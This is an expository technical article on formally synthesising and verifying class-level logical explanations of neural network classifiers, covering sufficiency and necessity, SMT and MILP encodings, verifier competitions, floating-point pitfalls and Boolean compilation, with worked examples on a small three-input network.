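# Formal synthesis of class-level explanations for neural network classifiers

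## What it means to explain a whole class

A class-level explanation of a neural network classifier is a logical formula over the network's inputs that describes which inputs the network assigns to a given class. For a network that sorts patients into high and low risk of a heart attack, an explanation of the high-risk class would be a condition on inputs such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure that describes which patients the network puts in that class. Formal synthesis constructs such formulas using programs that do logical and arithmetic reasoning, so that the match between formula and network is proved. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces the wider field, formal explainability, to two research teams who independently wanted a formal alternative to the mostly informal explanation methods of the time.

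### The network and its domain

A classifier takes a list of values, called features, and returns one class from a finite set. The standard classifier in this field is the feed-forward network, where values pass through layers of neurons in one direction. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a fixed number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron is active on an input if its sum is positive, and inactive otherwise. The output layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU, and the network returns the class whose neuron has the highest output.

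Each feature also has a permitted domain, either a finite set of values or a bounded interval. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Sharygina, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for this restriction: training data are finite and cover only a finite range, and a network's behaviour far outside that range is unpredictable. The restriction also matters logically, because whether a formula correctly describes a class can depend on where the domain ends, as an example below will show.

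Sharygina and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a network small enough to solve by hand. It has three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 4, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

- h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)
- h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)
- o1 = h1 − 4h2
- o2 = −h1 + 4h2

The network predicts class c1 if o1 ≥ o2 and class c2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h1 = 5 and h2 = 0, so o1 = 5 and o2 = −5, and the network predicts c1. For the input (0, 4, 3), h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, so o1 = −1 and o2 = 1, and the network predicts c2.

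In general, the network predicts c1 exactly when o1 ≥ 0, because o2 = −o1. This condition is equivalent to h1 ≥ 4h2. The inputs are never negative, so 2x1 + x3 is never negative and h1 equals 2x1 + x3. Only h2 needs to be split into cases.

If x2 ≤ x1 + x3, then h2 = 0. The condition becomes h1 ≥ 0, which always holds, so the input is in c1.

If x2 > x1 + x3, then h2 = x2 − x1 − x3. The condition becomes 2x1 + x3 ≥ 4(x2 − x1 − x3), which rearranges to 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2.

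The two cases can be combined. Whenever x2 ≤ x1 + x3, we have 4x2 ≤ 4x1 + 4x3 ≤ 6x1 + 5x3, so the inequality from the other case also holds. The network therefore predicts c1 exactly when **6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2**, which means that its decision boundary is a single plane through the cube, despite the layers and cut-offs.

The plane divides the cube unevenly, with c2 filling 4/45 of the domain (8.9%) and c1 filling the other 41/45 (91.1%). When x2 has a fixed value t, the c2 inputs satisfy 6x1 + 5x3 < 4t, which is a right triangle with legs 2t/3 and 4t/5 and area 4t²/15. The legs are at most 8/3 and 16/5, so the triangle always fits inside the cube. Integrating the area over t from 0 to 4 gives c2 a volume of 256/45, out of 64 for the whole cube.

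### One decision and a whole class

Most work on explanation starts from a single input. Marques-Silva distinguishes the local explanation problem, which concerns a classifier and one prediction, from the global one, which concerns a classifier and a class. The best-known formal answer to the local problem is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take.

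For the input (1, 1, 3), Sharygina and colleagues give the abductive explanation x1 = 1 and x3 = 3. Under the exact rule, these two values guarantee c1 because 6x1 + 5x3 is 21, while 4x2 can never exceed 16. Neither value is enough alone, because (1, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3) both fall in c2. The explanation answers why this particular input went to c1 by showing that x2 made no difference.

It says very little about c1, though. The inputs with x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 form a line segment through the cube, with no volume at all, and even a close neighbour such as (1.1, 1, 3) lies outside it. A person who wants to know what puts inputs into c1 in general needs a description of the class region, the set of all inputs in the permitted domain that the network assigns to the class. (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, call the same set the class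 space.)

Once a class formula exists, it is fairly easy to derive explanations of single decisions from it. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) does this for a different type of classifier. It represents all the instances of a class by one formula and uses that formula to work out the reasons for individual decisions. The same method works for the small network. Substituting x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 into 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 gives 21 ≥ 4x2, which holds for every permitted x2, so the local explanation follows from the class rule. Building a class formula from local explanations is harder, because each one covers only a small part of the region and it must be shown that together they cover the whole region.

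### Sufficient, necessary and exact conditions

A formula can relate to a class region in two basic ways. It is a sufficient condition for the class if every permitted input that satisfies it belongs to the class. It is a necessary condition if every permitted input that belongs to the class satisfies it. Writing φ for the formula, κ(x) for the class that the network assigns to input x, and c for the class in question:

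- sufficient: for all permitted x, φ(x) ⇒ κ(x) = c
- necessary: for all permitted x, κ(x) = c ⇒ φ(x)

A formula with both properties is an exact, or precise, explanation, meaning that it holds on the whole class region and nowhere else. Labbaf and colleagues call such a formula a classification rule. For example, 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 is a classification rule for c1.

Sharygina and colleagues give x1 + x3 ≥ 4 as a sufficient condition for c1. It works because 6x1 + 5x3 is at least 5(x1 + x3), hence at least 20, while 4x2 is at most 16. The bound on 4x2 holds because the domain limits x2 to at most 4. If x2 could go up to 6, the input (0, 6, 4) would satisfy the formula but be classified as c2, so the formula would no longer be sufficient for the same network.

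The formula 3(x1 + x3) ≥ 2x2 is a necessary condition for c1. Every c1 input satisfies 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, so it also satisfies 6(x1 + x3) ≥ 4x2, and halving both sides gives the formula. The condition is not sufficient, because (0, 4, 3) satisfies it (9 ≥ 8) but belongs to c2.

With two classes, a formula is sufficient for c1 exactly when its negation is necessary for c2. For example, the condition x2 ≤ x1 + x3, under which h2 is inactive, guarantees c1, so every c2 input must satisfy x2 > x1 + x3. With more classes, the negation is necessary for all the other classes taken together, which is usually less interesting.

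Most published definitions of a formal explanation require only sufficiency. The "space explanations" of Labbaf and colleagues are sufficient conditions of any shape, with exact rules as a special case. Marques-Silva covers both sufficient and necessary conditions, using a toy decision list for recognising dolphins. The rules apply in order: an animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, an animal with many teeth is a dolphin; otherwise, an animal of length 4 is not a dolphin; any other animal is a dolphin. The class "not a dolphin" has two minimal sufficient conditions, which are having gills, and having few teeth together with length 4. Joined with "or", they describe the class exactly. An animal with many teeth and no gills is always a dolphin, so having gills or few teeth is a necessary condition for being a non-dolphin. It is not sufficient, because many dolphins also have few teeth.

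### Why neither property is enough

The formula "true" is necessary for every class of every classifier, because every input satisfies it. The formula "false" is vacuously sufficient for every class, because no input satisfies it, so there can be no counterexample outside the class. Both claims can be proved, but neither formula is useful as an explanation.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) defines a logical explanation of a class as a *satisfiable* formula that is sufficient for the class, which rules out "false". The 2025 definition of a space explanation does not require satisfiability, although the general notion of abduction behind it does require consistency. Satisfiability must also be checked within the network's input domain. The formula x1 = 5 has solutions among the real numbers but none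 in the small network's domain, a cube that stops at 4, so over that domain it is equivalent to "false".

Requiring a sufficient formula to be satisfiable rules out "false" but still allows near-trivial formulas. The formula x1 = 1 ∧ x2 = 1 ∧ x3 = 3 is satisfiable and sufficient for c1, yet it describes a single point. Kolárik and colleagues note that single sample points are the smallest explanations their definition allows. Similarly, many necessary formulas are near-trivial because they exclude hardly anything. So as well as checking the yes-or-no properties, one needs to measure how much of the class a formula captures and how much it includes from outside the class.

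Coverage is the share of the class region that satisfies the explanation. Separation is the share of the inputs satisfying the explanation that belong to the class. Readers who know statistics will recognise recall and precision. A necessary condition has 100% coverage, and a sufficient condition that some input satisfies has 100% separation. For class c1 of the small network, measured by volume:

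| Formula | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Coverage | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | no | yes | 100% | 91.1% |
| false | vacuously | no | 0% | undefined |
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | yes | no | 0% | 100% (along the segment) |
| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | yes | no | 54.9% | 100% |
| 3(x1 + x3) ≥ 2x2 | no | yes | 100% | 98.4% |
| 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 | yes | yes | 100% | 100% |

A separation figure means little unless the reader knows how much of the domain the class fills. The formula "true" reaches 91.1% for c1 only because c1 is a big class. As an explanation of c2, the same formula reaches 8.9%. The necessary condition x2 > x1 + x3 for c2 reaches 53.3%, which is low compared with the numbers in the table but six times the figure for "true".

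Volume is also only one way to measure a share, and it counts every part of the cube equally. Real patients or photographs are concentrated in small parts of their feature space, so a formula with high coverage by volume might miss most of the inputs that ever occur. Even scores of 100% on both shares fall slightly short of proving that a formula is exact, because they ignore sets too thin to have volume. For example, replacing ≥ with > in the exact rule leaves both shares at 100%, but the new formula is no longer necessary because it misses ties such as (2, 3, 0), where both sides equal 12 and the network predicts c1.

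The network's own arithmetic, together with the condition that output c wins, is always an exact explanation of class c, but it explains nothing to a person who already found the network opaque. Listing the cases is no better in general. Once we fix which ReLU neurons are active, the rest of the network is linear, so a class region is a finite collection of polytopes, regions bounded by finitely many linear inequalities (some of them strict, depending on ties). The small network needed two cases, which happened to merge. The heart-attack model that Labbaf and colleagues trained has 50 hidden neurons, which makes 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, combinations of active and inactive neurons, even if most are impossible. Sharygina and colleagues name generality and readability as the two main aspects of an explanation's quality and observe that they often conflict. Practical methods therefore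 give up some coverage, separation or readability, and they differ a good deal in which they give up.

### Proof over all inputs against rules fitted to samples

The most widely used explanation tools take a different approach. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), learns a simple, readable model around one prediction. It perturbs the input, records how the classifier responds, and fits a model to the results, typically a linear one, giving more weight to samples near the original input. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, based on Shapley values from game theory. Marques-Silva points out that SHAP only approximates those values, because computing them exactly is usually infeasible.

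*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) comes closest to the definitions above. It looks for an if-then rule that is sufficient for a prediction with high probability. Among perturbed inputs that are drawn from a chosen distribution and satisfy the rule, at least 95% must get the same prediction as the original. *Anchors* cannot compute that percentage directly either, so it estimates it from samples and accepts a rule once they show with enough confidence that the rule meets the threshold. It defines "coverage" as the probability that the rule applies to a random perturbed input, which differs from the coverage in the table. If the perturbations were uniform over the cube, x1 + x3 ≥ 4 would have a coverage of 50% in this sense, against 54.9% of the c1 region. With the same perturbations and a threshold of 90% instead of 95%, the empty rule, which applies to everything, would pass as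 an anchor for c1.

Sampling can miss the inputs on which an explanation fails. Suppose someone guesses that x1 + x3 ≥ 3 is sufficient for c1 and tests the guess on 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly from those that satisfy it. The guess is wrong because it fails at (0, 4, 3) and in a small wedge around that point, which makes up 1/5,520 of the inputs that satisfy the formula. There is about an 83% chance that all 1,000 samples land in c1, and even with 10,000 samples there is a 16% chance of finding no failure. The correct threshold is 3.2, since 5 × 3.2 = 16, the maximum value of 4x2. Sampling can show that failures are rare but not that there are none. A solver that checks the formula against the network either finds a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the rule, or proves that none exists.

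A rule that holds 99.98% of the time is good enough for many purposes. The remaining 0.02% matters when inputs don't arrive at random, either because somebody is searching for the failures or because the real data happen to fall in the wedge. It also matters when the samples come from a narrower range than the inputs the network will receive in use. Marques-Silva cites an informal explanation that was consistent with both an approved bank loan application and a declined one, which is hard to defend to the applicant. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, likewise object that LIME and similar methods highlight influential features but give no guarantee about where the decision boundary lies.

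Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, measured the gap for explanations of single images. For 100 images from each of three standard collections, they checked whether the parts of the image that Anchors picked out fixed the prediction when all the other pixels could vary within a bounded neighbourhood of their original values. They did for 25% of the handwritten digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 set. The paper's own explanations passed every time because a verifier had already checked them. This is a harsh test for Anchors, since one bad input anywhere in the neighbourhood counts as failure and Anchors is only meant to ensure that bad inputs are uncommon among its own perturbations. The results show that "sufficient with high probability" and "sufficient" are very different properties on realistic networks,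 though a 3% pass rate doesn't mean that the rules mispredict 97% of the time. Anchors was also much faster, taking about half a second per digit and a seventh of a second per traffic sign, while the verified explanations took about two minutes and nearly three hours.

A proof of this kind concerns only the network. It can show that the network labels every patient who meets some condition "high risk", but it doesn't show whether those patients are in danger.

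## Putting the two conditions to a solver

Sufficiency and necessity are claims about every input in the domain, and a continuous domain has too many inputs to test individually. An exception to either claim can instead be written as a list of constraints, and a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can check whether any input meets them all. SMT solvers work on formulas that combine logic and arithmetic, and they return a solution if one exists.

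Before 2017, this worked only for very small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) put the limit of earlier dedicated tools at about 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. The paper's solver, also called Reluplex, handled 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. These networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and each used five measurements to choose one of five advisories, such as "clear of conflict".

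Two of the properties that Katz and colleagues proved closely resemble class-level explanations. One is that the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, which is a sufficient condition for that class. The other is that it never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. This implies a necessary condition for the class, that the other aircraft is not close or not on a collision course. People had supplied these conditions, so Reluplex only had to check them.

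Some of the original ACAS Xu queries took days, and a few never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools in the field's annual competition answered all 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The runner-up in 2026 answered 3,108. Its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

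These scores don't carry over directly to class-level explanations. Most competition queries cover a limited part of the input space, such as a small neighbourhood of one image, while a class-level query covers the whole domain. The closest match is a set of 12 queries about whether safety conditions hold in every permitted state of control systems with two to six inputs. Three tools solved all 12. Image classifiers are still difficult even in small neighbourhoods. The best tool solved 38 of 60 queries about networks trained to resist perturbations, though the benchmark's designer had chosen these queries partly for their difficulty, and α,β-CROWN had already failed on 18 of them with 1,000 seconds for each.

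### The network as constraints

Kolárik and colleagues build the formula from three parts: the network, the domain and the outcome. For the small network with three inputs, and the outcome "not c1", the parts are:

- sums in the hidden layer: s1 = 2x1 + x3 and s2 = −x1 + x2 − x3
- ReLU: h1 = s1 if s1 > 0, else 0; h2 = s2 if s2 > 0, else 0
- outputs: o1 = h1 − 4h2 and o2 = −h1 + 4h2
- domain: x1, x2 and x3 each between 0 and 4
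- not c1: o2 > o1

Training has finished by this point, so the weights are constants and every line except the ReLU one is linear. The standard input language for SMT solvers has an if-then-else term, which expresses ReLU directly.

With more than two classes, "not c" is a disjunction, true when at least one other output exceeds the output for c. A classifier of handwritten digits needs nine alternatives. The condition "c" is a conjunction, because the output for c must equal or exceed every other output. The small network assigns ties to c1, so "not c2" must be written as o1 ≥ o2. A strict inequality would exclude tied inputs such as (2, 3, 0), and a wrong explanation of c2 could pass the check.

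Another option is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which all constraints are linear but some variables may take only whole values. Here each ReLU gets a binary variable δ that acts as a switch. It also needs a lower bound l (zero or below) and an upper bound u (zero or above) on the sum s:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

For the second hidden neuron, s2 can range from −8 to 4. With δ = 1, the last line becomes h2 ≤ s2, which together with h2 ≥ s2 gives h2 = s2. With δ = 0, the middle line becomes h2 ≤ 0, so h2 = 0 and s2 cannot be positive. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that these constraints match ReLU exactly, for one neuron and for a whole network, as long as the bounds are valid. The first neuron needs no switch because its sum is never negative.

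*Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains that bounds that are too wide cause numerical problems, while bounds that are too tight make the encoding wrong. For example, if u is set to 2 instead of 4 for the second neuron, inputs with s2 above 2 have no valid value of h2, so the encoding excludes them. The solver would then find no exception to the claim that x2 − x1 − x3 ≥ 3 is sufficient for c1, although every input satisfying that formula belongs to c2. Many modern solvers remove the need to choose bounds by hand, because they accept "if δ = 0, then h = 0" as a constraint and work out the constants themselves.

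### The separation query and the coverage query

For a candidate formula F and a class c, the two questions are:

- **Separation query:** is there a solution to "F, network, domain, not c"?
- **Coverage query:** is there a solution to "not F, network, domain, c"?

If the separation query has no solution, F is sufficient for c. If the coverage query has none, F is necessary. If neither has one, F is exact. To rule out formulas equivalent to "false", one should also check that "F, domain" has a solution. This check doesn't involve the network.

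Suppose the candidate for c1 is x1 + x3 ≥ 3. The separation query has the solution (0, 4, 3), which belongs to c2, so the formula is too general and must be made stricter. Excluding only that point would not help, because its neighbours fail too. If the threshold is raised slightly, the solver can return (0, 4, 3.1), and then a point where x1 + x3 is even closer to 3.2. It is more efficient to use a MILP solver to find the upper limit of x1 + x3 among the counterexamples. That limit is 3.2, and x1 + x3 ≥ 3.2 passes.

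The stricter candidate x1 + x3 ≥ 4 also passes the separation query but fails the coverage query at (0, 0, 0). Both outputs are zero there and the tie goes to c1, so the formula misses a member of the class and must be weakened. The usual repair is to add an alternative with "or" that covers the missed input and, ideally, many others like it. The second neuron is inactive at the origin, and every input with this neuron inactive is in c1, so we can add the whole region where it is inactive, x2 ≤ x1 + x3. This region contains the old one, because x2 cannot exceed x1 + x3 when x1 + x3 ≥ 4, so the new formula simplifies to x2 ≤ x1 + x3. Coverage rises from 54.9% to 91.5% and separation stays at 100%.

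The new formula still misses some of c1, including (2, 3, 0). The table gives one possible solution to each query for five candidates:

| Candidate for c1 | Separation query | Coverage query |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x3 ≥ 3 | (0, 4, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | no solution | (0, 0, 0) |
| x2 ≤ x1 + x3 | no solution | (2, 3, 0) |
| 3(x1 + x3) ≥ 2x2 | (0, 4, 3) | no solution |
| 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 | no solution | no solution |

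Making a formula stricter can reduce coverage and making it weaker can reduce separation, so fixing a failure in one query can create a counterexample for the other. The queries also don't measure how much coverage or separation a formula achieves. A solver could return the same counterexample, (0, 0, 0), for a formula that covers half of c1 and for one that covers almost none of it.

An SMT solver accepts F in any form, but specialised network verifiers have been more restrictive. Many of their queries describe the permitted inputs as a box, with one interval per feature, which cannot express a condition such as x1 + x3 ≥ 4. The designers of one competition benchmark got around a similar limit by adding connections that carry the inputs through to the output layer, where the file format allowed the condition they needed. Ladner and colleagues describe a more expressive format, introduced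 in 2026, that should reduce the need for such workarounds.

### Splitting on neurons

If we fix which neurons are active, the query becomes linear and easy to solve. For the exact rule 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, only the second neuron has two possible phases, so the separation query splits into two linear problems. If the neuron is inactive, "not c1" requires 2x1 + x3 < 0, which the domain rules out. If it is active, "not c1" requires 6x1 + 5x3 < 4x2, which contradicts the rule. The coverage query splits in the same way, and all four cases end in a contradiction, which proves that the rule is exact.

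With n neurons that could be active or inactive, there may be 2ⁿ such cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. A competition benchmark by Edoardo Manino helps show why. It turns random logic puzzles, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short conditions, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each network's outputs can meet a certain condition exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all these puzzles.

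Real networks usually take less work to solve than the worst case. Reluplex lets a neuron's input and output temporarily disagree with ReLU, corrects them step by step, and splits on the neuron only if that doesn't work. Katz and colleagues found that many of the neurons never needed a split. Some neurons can also be settled as active or inactive before the search starts. When x1 + x3 ≥ 4, for example, the second neuron of the small network is never active. This helps less when F covers a large part of the domain, because more neurons can then be active for some inputs and inactive for others.

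A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". One fast incomplete check lets the switch δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP problem into a single linear one. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) shows that a neuron's output can then take any value from its true value up to u(s − l)/(u − l).

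For the second neuron, with its bounds of −8 and 4, the relaxed limit is (s2 + 8)/3. Consider x1 + x3 ≥ 4 again, at the input (0, 4, 4). The true value of h2 is 0, and the network predicts c1. The relaxed problem allows h2 = 8/3, which makes 4h2 larger than h1 and produces a false counterexample. The check must then return "unknown", even though the formula is sufficient. But if a relaxed problem has no solution, that is a valid proof, because relaxing only adds possibilities. The strongest tools combine the two approaches. They first compute quick bounds by passing linear limits through the layers, and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

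SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in 2026, shows how much the case-splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries one round of bounds and gives up if that is inconclusive. On the ACAS Xu queries, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs. On the control-system queries that cover every permitted state, it found all six counterexamples and none of the six proofs. So a quick method may well be enough to reject bad candidates for a class-level explanation, but confirming a good one tends to need the full search.

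Counterexamples are also easier to trust, because anyone can check them by running the network. A "no solution" answer depends on the verifier being free of bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "no solution" answer.

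### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

All these constraints treat the network's values as real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that even the order of additions then affects the result.

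The small network shows the effect if it runs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The input x1 = 3 × 2⁻²⁵, x2 = 3.75 + 3 × 2⁻²² and x3 = 3 + 2⁻²¹, which is very close to (0, 3.75, 3), satisfies 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, so it belongs to c1 in real arithmetic. If the computer calculates s2 as (x2 − x1) − x3, rounding eliminates x1 and the network predicts c2. If it calculates (x2 − x3) − x1 instead, the network predicts c1. The proof that the rule is exact holds for the network in real arithmetic, which is a slightly different function from the one the computer runs.

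It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented efficient ways to find inputs that expose false proofs by two verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested certificates that every input within a given distance of an image is classified the same way as the image. Three normally trained image classifiers all had false certificates, but only at distances of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search at the usual distances found none.

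Murray then tampered with the networks by adding a huge constant to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This causes large rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic but changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, so a check in real arithmetic cannot distinguish the tampered network from the original. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certified test images now had a nearby image that the network classified differently. For colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

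One remedy is to bound the total rounding error and require a safety margin larger than that bound. For the small network, the separation query would use o2 > o1 − m instead of o2 > o1, where m is the margin. The condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 passes with any margin up to 8, so rounding error is too small to invalidate it. The exact rule fails with any positive margin because it follows the decision boundary, where o1 and o2 are equal. Murray's own certifier uses such a margin and rejects all the false certificates from the experiments.

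Verifying the floating-point program directly would avoid the problem, but the tools are not yet reliable enough. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, and on average the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%. SMT solvers can also handle floating-point arithmetic, but Kolárik and colleagues consider sound solving much harder with it and use real arithmetic for their explanations.

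## Boolean formulas for a whole class, 2018 to 2025

The first methods for building class formulas dealt with classifiers whose features take only a few values, usually 0 and 1. A class region is then a finite set, and a formula for it needs only "and", "or" and "not". Suppose each input of the small three-input network could only be 0 (low) or 4 (high). The network would put only (0, 4, 0) in c2 and the other seven possible inputs in c1. The exact explanation of c2 would be "x1 is low, and x2 is high, and x3 is low", and that of c1 would be "x1 is high, or x2 is low, or x3 is high".

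Checking every input is easy with three features, but 40 binary features give about a trillion inputs, so a method has to find the formula without listing them all.

### Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) starts from the observation that a two-class classifier with discrete features is a yes-or-no function of those features, however it works internally. The classifiers in the paper are Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a class and output "yes" if it reaches a threshold. Compiling such a classifier means building a logical structure that gives the same output for every input without calculating probabilities.

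For binary features, the structure is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a flow chart in which each node tests one feature. Every route tests the features in the same order and ends at "yes" or "no". Routes can join, which makes the diagram smaller than a tree. An OBDD for "a and (b or c)" needs only three nodes. It tests a first and ends at "no" if a is 0. Otherwise it tests b and ends at "yes" if b is 1. If b is 0, it tests c and ends at "yes" if c is 1 and "no" if c is 0.

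Shih and colleagues built on a 2003 algorithm by Chan and Darwiche for naive Bayes classifiers, which are Bayesian networks that treat the features as independent within each class. The algorithm adds one feature at a time and merges two branches whenever the remaining features would lead to the same decisions on both. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives an example with three pregnancy tests and a threshold of 90%. The probability of pregnancy is 94.8% if the first test is positive and the second negative, and 92.4% if those results are reversed. Any given result of the third test then leads to the same decision in both cases, so the two branches merge.

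Merging limits the size of the diagram to the order of 2^(n/2) nodes for n binary features. After i tests, there are at most 2^i branches. When k tests remain, only the current probability matters. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, the remaining classifier can change at most 2^k times, because each change switches at least one of the 2^k combinations of remaining results from "no" to "yes". The limit on the diagram's width is therefore highest near the middle, at about a million nodes for 40 features. Shih and colleagues found that real diagrams can be much smaller. They also proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on all of them.

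Once the diagram exists, many questions about the class are easy to answer. For example, a single pass through the diagram counts the members of the class. In the diagram for "a and (b or c)", the c node accepts half of the inputs that reach it, so the b node accepts three quarters and the a node accepts three eighths, or three of the eight inputs. Coverage and separation are ratios of such counts, so a compiled classifier gives their exact values, while the two solver queries only show whether each one is 100%.

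### Neural networks with binary signals

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, applied the same approach to networks with inputs of 0 or 1 and step activations. Each neuron in such a network is a Boolean function because it outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. One of their examples outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough, and if C is 1, both are needed. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" hold.

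The algorithm for naive Bayes classifiers also works for these neurons, but it only scaled to networks with dozens of features. The diagram tests one feature at a time, and each node only needs to record the sum so far. If the weights are whole numbers, this sum has at most about W possible values, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. A diagram for n features then has on the order of n × W nodes, which allowed Shi and colleagues to compile networks with hundreds of features.

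The weights are converted to whole numbers by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals. Keeping two decimals gives W = 367 for the example neuron, but weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 define the same function with W = 4. Dropping decimals can also change some of a neuron's decisions, so the compiled formula is exact for the rounded network but may be wrong for the original.

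Connecting the compiled neurons produces a Boolean circuit for the whole network, but this circuit may still be hard to analyse. Shi and colleagues convert it gate by gate into a sentential decision diagram, a generalisation of the OBDD that can be exponentially smaller. Each step combines two diagrams and is fast relative to their sizes, but the result can be as large as the product of those sizes, so a network with many gates may produce a very large diagram.

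A case study on handwritten digits used compiled networks to calculate how many pixels must change before the decision changes, averaged over all possible images. Two networks trained on the same data were both very accurate but differed greatly on this measure. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) also builds binary decision diagrams for single neurons, using values of −1 and 1. According to Darwiche, most work on such networks has aimed at verification rather than explanation.

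Numeric features have to be divided into intervals first. This loses nothing for a decision tree, because the tree only compares each feature with a few fixed thresholds. Darwiche gives a tree that uses age and body mass index (BMI), and its formula for "yes" simplifies to "BMI at least 30, or BMI at least 27 and age at least 18, or BMI at least 25 and age at least 40". No finite set of intervals can represent the small network exactly on its full domain. Its boundary, 6x1 + 5x3 = 4x2, runs diagonally through the cube, so some of the boxes formed by the intervals will always contain inputs from both classes.

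### Prime implicants

A decision diagram is exact, but it may be hard to read. Listing its prime implicants turns it into a set of rules. An implicant of a class is a conjunction of feature values that is sufficient for the class. It is prime if dropping any value would make it insufficient. For "a and (b or c)", the conjunction "a and b and c" is an implicant but not a prime one, because "a and b" is already sufficient. The prime implicants are "a and b" and "a and c".

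Joining all the prime implicants of a class with "or" gives an exact explanation of the class. Each prime implicant is sufficient for membership, so any input that satisfies one belongs to the class. Every member also satisfies at least one, because its complete list of feature values is an implicant, and dropping unnecessary values one by one leaves a prime implicant that the member still satisfies.

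Shih and colleagues describe a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, passing the entrance exam and a good grade average. It admits 6 of the 16 possible applicants. Their table of decisions yields three prime implicants:

- work experience and good grades
- first application, exam passed and good grades
- work experience, first application and exam passed

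These three rules match the classifier on every applicant. The list can be far longer for other classifiers, even for a single neuron. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least 11 of 21 features are present has 352,716 prime implicants, one for each choice of 11 features. No shorter "or" of conjunctions is exact, because each input with exactly 11 features present needs its own rule that mentions all 11. The OBDD for the same neuron has only 121 nodes besides the two answers, because each node records how many features have been present and absent so far. A language that allows counting can describe the neuron in one phrase, "at least 11 of 21".

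### Explanations and counterexamples

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) studies prime implicants under the name "absolute explanations"; Marques-Silva's later survey calls them global abductive explanations. The paper pairs them with "counterexamples", minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a different class. Such a counterexample usually covers many inputs, whereas the counterexample a solver returns is a single input.

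Their main result is that every explanation contradicts every counterexample: there is always some feature to which the two give different values. If there were no such feature, some input would satisfy both, and the classifier would have to place it both inside and outside the class. For "a and (b or c)", the contradictions are:

| | Counterexample {not a} | Counterexample {not b, not c} |
|---|---|---|
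| **Explanation {a, b}** | differ on a | differ on b |
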